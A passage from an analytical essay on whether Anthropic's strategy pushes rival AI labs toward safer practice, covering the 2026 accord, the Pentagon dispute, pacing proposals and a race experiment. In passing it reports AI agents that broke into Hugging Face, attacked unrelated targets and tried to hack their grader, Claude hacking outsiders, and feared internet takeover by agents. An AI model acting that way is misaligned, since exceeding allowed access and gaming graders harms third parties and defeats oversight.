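The government was also pressing for outside scrutiny. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House met the leading companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Google DeepMind announced its own experiment with outside testing two weeks before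 Amodei's pledge, so it was not responding to that pledge. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy, which is a different idea from putting evaluators in the office.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

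- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole system

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

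The accord calls for an outside evaluator, but not for companies to treat that evaluator like an employee. OpenAI's pilot probably meets this lower standard. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it credited the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. Companies rarely like to credit a competitor, so this omission is weak evidence. Still, it is consistent with a plausible explanation, that Anthropic's example prompted Altman's pledge and the accord's easier terms shaped what OpenAI delivered.

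Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord and faced the same political pressure, but none of them appears to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. So the accord alone was probably not enough to produce OpenAI's programme, though OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in. Internal documents from before 12 September would help most, because Anthropic deserves less credit if OpenAI was already negotiating this kind of access by then.

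### Did customers reward Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart over the following days.

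The downloads may reflect the customer channel, with members of the public rewarding Anthropic for a stand that lost it a government customer, but they are a poor measure of that reward. The dispute was major news, and publicity alone can send an app up the charts. Many people who download a free app also never pay for it. Judging whether the refusal helped Anthropic commercially would require data on how many of the new users stayed and subscribed, how many left ChatGPT, and how much business Anthropic lost because of the government's label.

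Whether OpenAI changed its behaviour matters more for the race to the top. OpenAI took the contract and said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic may have gained by being careful, but its rival also gained by doing the opposite. The case for Anthropic's influence would be much stronger if OpenAI had tightened its terms after losing users, without pressure from Congress or its own staff.

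The refusal was also unusually easy for the public to notice and understand, unlike most protections against misuse.

### OpenAI proposes limits, and Anthropic replies

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

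OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still advance quickly.

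Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have influenced each other. In September, Amodei asked companies to agree on standards that would limit the pace of progress, and OpenAI's proposal is a version of that. But OpenAI released perplexity data for its own models in November, before Anthropic did. This looks like a small race to the top in which Anthropic followed, as Amodei has said sometimes happens.

OpenAI had its own reasons for concern. At the end of September, Altman had said that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Drafts of the proposal might show whether it began with Amodei's essay, OpenAI's incidents or its researchers' worries about more capable models.

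### Why competition may not be enough

Adler objects to relying on competition because it does not make every company safe enough. He calls this the adoption problem, because the best developer's practices offer little protection if another developer with a dangerous model ignores them. He therefore wants the law to set a minimum standard for everyone. FAR.AI's results support him, since attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

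Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's firings also show the risk of relying on companies to supervise themselves.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further than Adler. He told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling any broad regulation, and that "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He singled out Anthropic as the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety.

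Anthropic's record on California legislation only partly fits this charge. In 2024 it asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

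In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

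SB 53 turned a practice that Anthropic had helped start into a legal duty, including for companies that had been slow to adopt it. It is probably the clearest case of Anthropic supporting the kind of law that Tegmark says the companies stalled. But it is much narrower than SB 1047 and mainly requires transparency.

The law may also miss some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Developers must say how they will manage catastrophic risks, but they choose the safeguards themselves, so a company whose model can be broken for $300 could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

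## Does competing at the frontier speed up the race?

Competing at the frontier probably does speed up the race, and Amodei accepts this in exchange for the influence that comes with leading. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing that trade-off over six years, but that its record still justifies the strategy. Nobody has measured the acceleration well enough to say whether it outweighs the safety gains.

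### How a careful company accelerates the field

When Anthropic releases a better model, its rivals have to respond or lose customers. In May 2026, Todd looked for signs of acceleration in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Revenue across the frontier companies seemed to be growing faster because of Anthropic, and its Mythos model might have been ahead of the trend, especially on autonomous tasks. But Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in computing power could explain its performance. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell.

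Anthropic also attracts money and people. Some would have gone to its rivals anyway, so Anthropic speeds up the field only by attracting those that would not have. A company with a reputation for safety may attract more of them than most, because it can recruit people who would not have worked for a less careful developer. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in 2024 largely out of belief in its mission, and starting work there on training models to use computers.

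Finally, Anthropic gives other companies a respectable reason to race. Any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use Anthropic's argument that it is right to build a dangerous technology if somebody less careful would otherwise build it first.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played a simple race game in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

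Whoever was in front at the end won a large prize but could lose everything they had earned. The chance of losing it rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers expected players to play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the patterns they had not planned to test, the clearest was imitation. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had roughly 80–90% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

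The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind is a slight decrease in the odds of choosing Unsafe.

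Players were safer when their opponents were, and this imitation supports the case for a race to the top. But a company that takes the lead leaves its rivals behind, which may push them to take risks. Real AI companies could easily behave differently, because the players risked only their own winnings, while much of the harm from AI would fall on other people. Every pair also raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a new company joins a race, as Anthropic did.

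### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit?

A made-up calculation helps here. Suppose Anthropic's influence on other companies cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fraction *n*, and the acceleration it causes raises the risk by a fraction *a*. The risk is then (1 − *n*)(1 + *a*) times what it would have been without Anthropic, and the strategy helps only if

(1 − *n*)(1 + *a*) < 1

If Anthropic cuts the risk by 20% but also raises it by speeding up the race, a 25% rise would cancel the cut, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the risk would have been 10% without Anthropic, it would be 8.8% after the 20% cut and a 10% rise, but 11.2% if the rise were 40%.

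Nobody knows either number, but the calculation shows that neither evidence of better safety practices nor evidence of acceleration can settle the question alone.

### Critics of the founders and their judgement

Some of Anthropic's founders sped up AI development before they started the company. At OpenAI, Amodei and several future co-founders worked on GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. This work gave the industry a reason to build bigger models. Critics also point out that Anthropic has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models, including to the military.

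OpenAI might well have done the same work without Anthropic's founders, so this history is weak evidence of how much Anthropic has accelerated the field. It is more relevant to whether the founders are good judges of when advancing AI makes it safer.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic would give up its lead when it mattered most. Its leaders could always decide that the moment had not come, and they have already dropped their promise to pause even if rivals did not. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there until 2026, explains how well-meaning people could come to justify compromises on safety more easily. If they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind.

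According to Zarkesh, a former employee, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. This is one person's view, but it matches the change in Amodei's public statements between 2022 and 2026.

Jacob Coxon raised a similar worry when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected no rival to be as responsible (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

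Two current employees publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

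### Would others have built it anyway?

Anthropic's defenders reply that stopping would leave the race to less careful companies. Alexander (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Against SURA*. "SURA" is his name for the view that safety-minded companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as they can. They could then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research on very advanced models, which a company that had dropped out years earlier could not do.

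The plan requires a lead large enough to be useful. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), published under the pseudonym CA23, predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month, though it also says the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says that even if one company cannot stop the race, he is unsure whether it is moral to build such a technology because you expect to do it more safely. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

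The argument that others would build it anyway also leaves out timing. Others might have built the same models a year later, and a year could matter a great deal. The short gaps between companies don't show how much Anthropic has sped up the race, because each company may be moving faster than it would with fewer rivals close behind.

The argument over Claude 3 shows how hard this is to judge. Anthropic released it in March 2024, and the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people felt Anthropic had broken a promise not to push the frontier. In 2022, Amodei had said the company shouldn't race ahead, which strongly suggested such a policy but didn't quite promise it.

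It is unclear whether Claude 3 sped up the race. GPT-4 was a year old when Claude 3 came out, and OpenAI was surely going to replace it anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, probably too soon to have built it in response. Claude 3 could still have changed GPT-4o's release date or how much OpenAI spent on later models. OpenAI's internal plans from early 2024 would show whether it did.

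### What did holding models back achieve?

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, which delayed the race by about three months at most, since OpenAI then released ChatGPT. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an early forum post, warned that a release would speed up a race between Google and Microsoft. But Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, so Claude probably added little to the pressure on Google or Microsoft.

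Delaying Mythos in 2026 was a bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic was ahead. It first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

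This gave defenders a valuable head start. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws by October. Rivals were therefore catching up within months, and a four-month delay used up much of the time available.

But keeping a model from customers does not necessarily slow research, because the company can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this was speeding up its work. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. That fits with what Anthropic told investors days later about its AI research threshold.

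### Calvin's nine criticisms and Amodei's nine decisions

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill and listed nine things the company had done that troubled him. Amodei replied on 21 October with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides.

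| What Calvin criticised | How Amodei replied |
| --- | --- |
| Starting an in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it predates his call to slow down |
| Dropping unilateral commitments in RSP version 3.0; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
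| Blaming a misconfiguration, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; commenting that "you can't do safety from second place"; circulating a bill that would override some state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei's own list included the Mythos delay, strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for SB 53 and the dispute with the Pentagon. He also cited Anthropic's support for export controls, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its detailed safety reports, an essay on AI policy and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

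These were real sacrifices, but they only partly answer Calvin. His complaints about chips, computing power and AI-led research concern how fast Anthropic is moving. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but apart from the Mythos delay, little on Amodei's list slowed Anthropic itself. Calling the computing deals ordinary business doesn't answer him much either, because companies speed up a race through ordinary business.

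Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and does not see them as cynical, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He thinks the best available company may still not be good enough. Anthropic looks great to him if AI safety problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

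### The call for pacing

Amodei himself now thinks AI is advancing too fast. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
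3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators alone. The other steps need agreement from other companies or governments.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also alarmed him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

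He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acceleration did less harm in Anthropic's early years than it would do now, and *a* in the calculation above was small then. But early acceleration also brings the dangerous period closer, which leaves governments less time to prepare.

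In November Anthropic went beyond embedding evaluators by delaying its next model and halting new frontier releases until it had improved the classifiers that block misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. These measures slow Anthropic's own work, but the day before Amodei announced them, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

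Amodei also asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

This effectively concedes that setting an example is not enough to control the speed of AI development. A rival can copy the use of embedded evaluators without falling far behind, but a company that slows down alone falls behind everyone who doesn't. Amodei still hopes that pacing will encourage a race to the top. Commercial success may also help him win the laws he wants by giving Anthropic more influence over policy.

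So far Anthropic has used that influence unevenly. The draft bill it circulated in the autumn left out some of the ideas in the September essay. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said this was because the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's November outline includes them, but it is not yet a bill.
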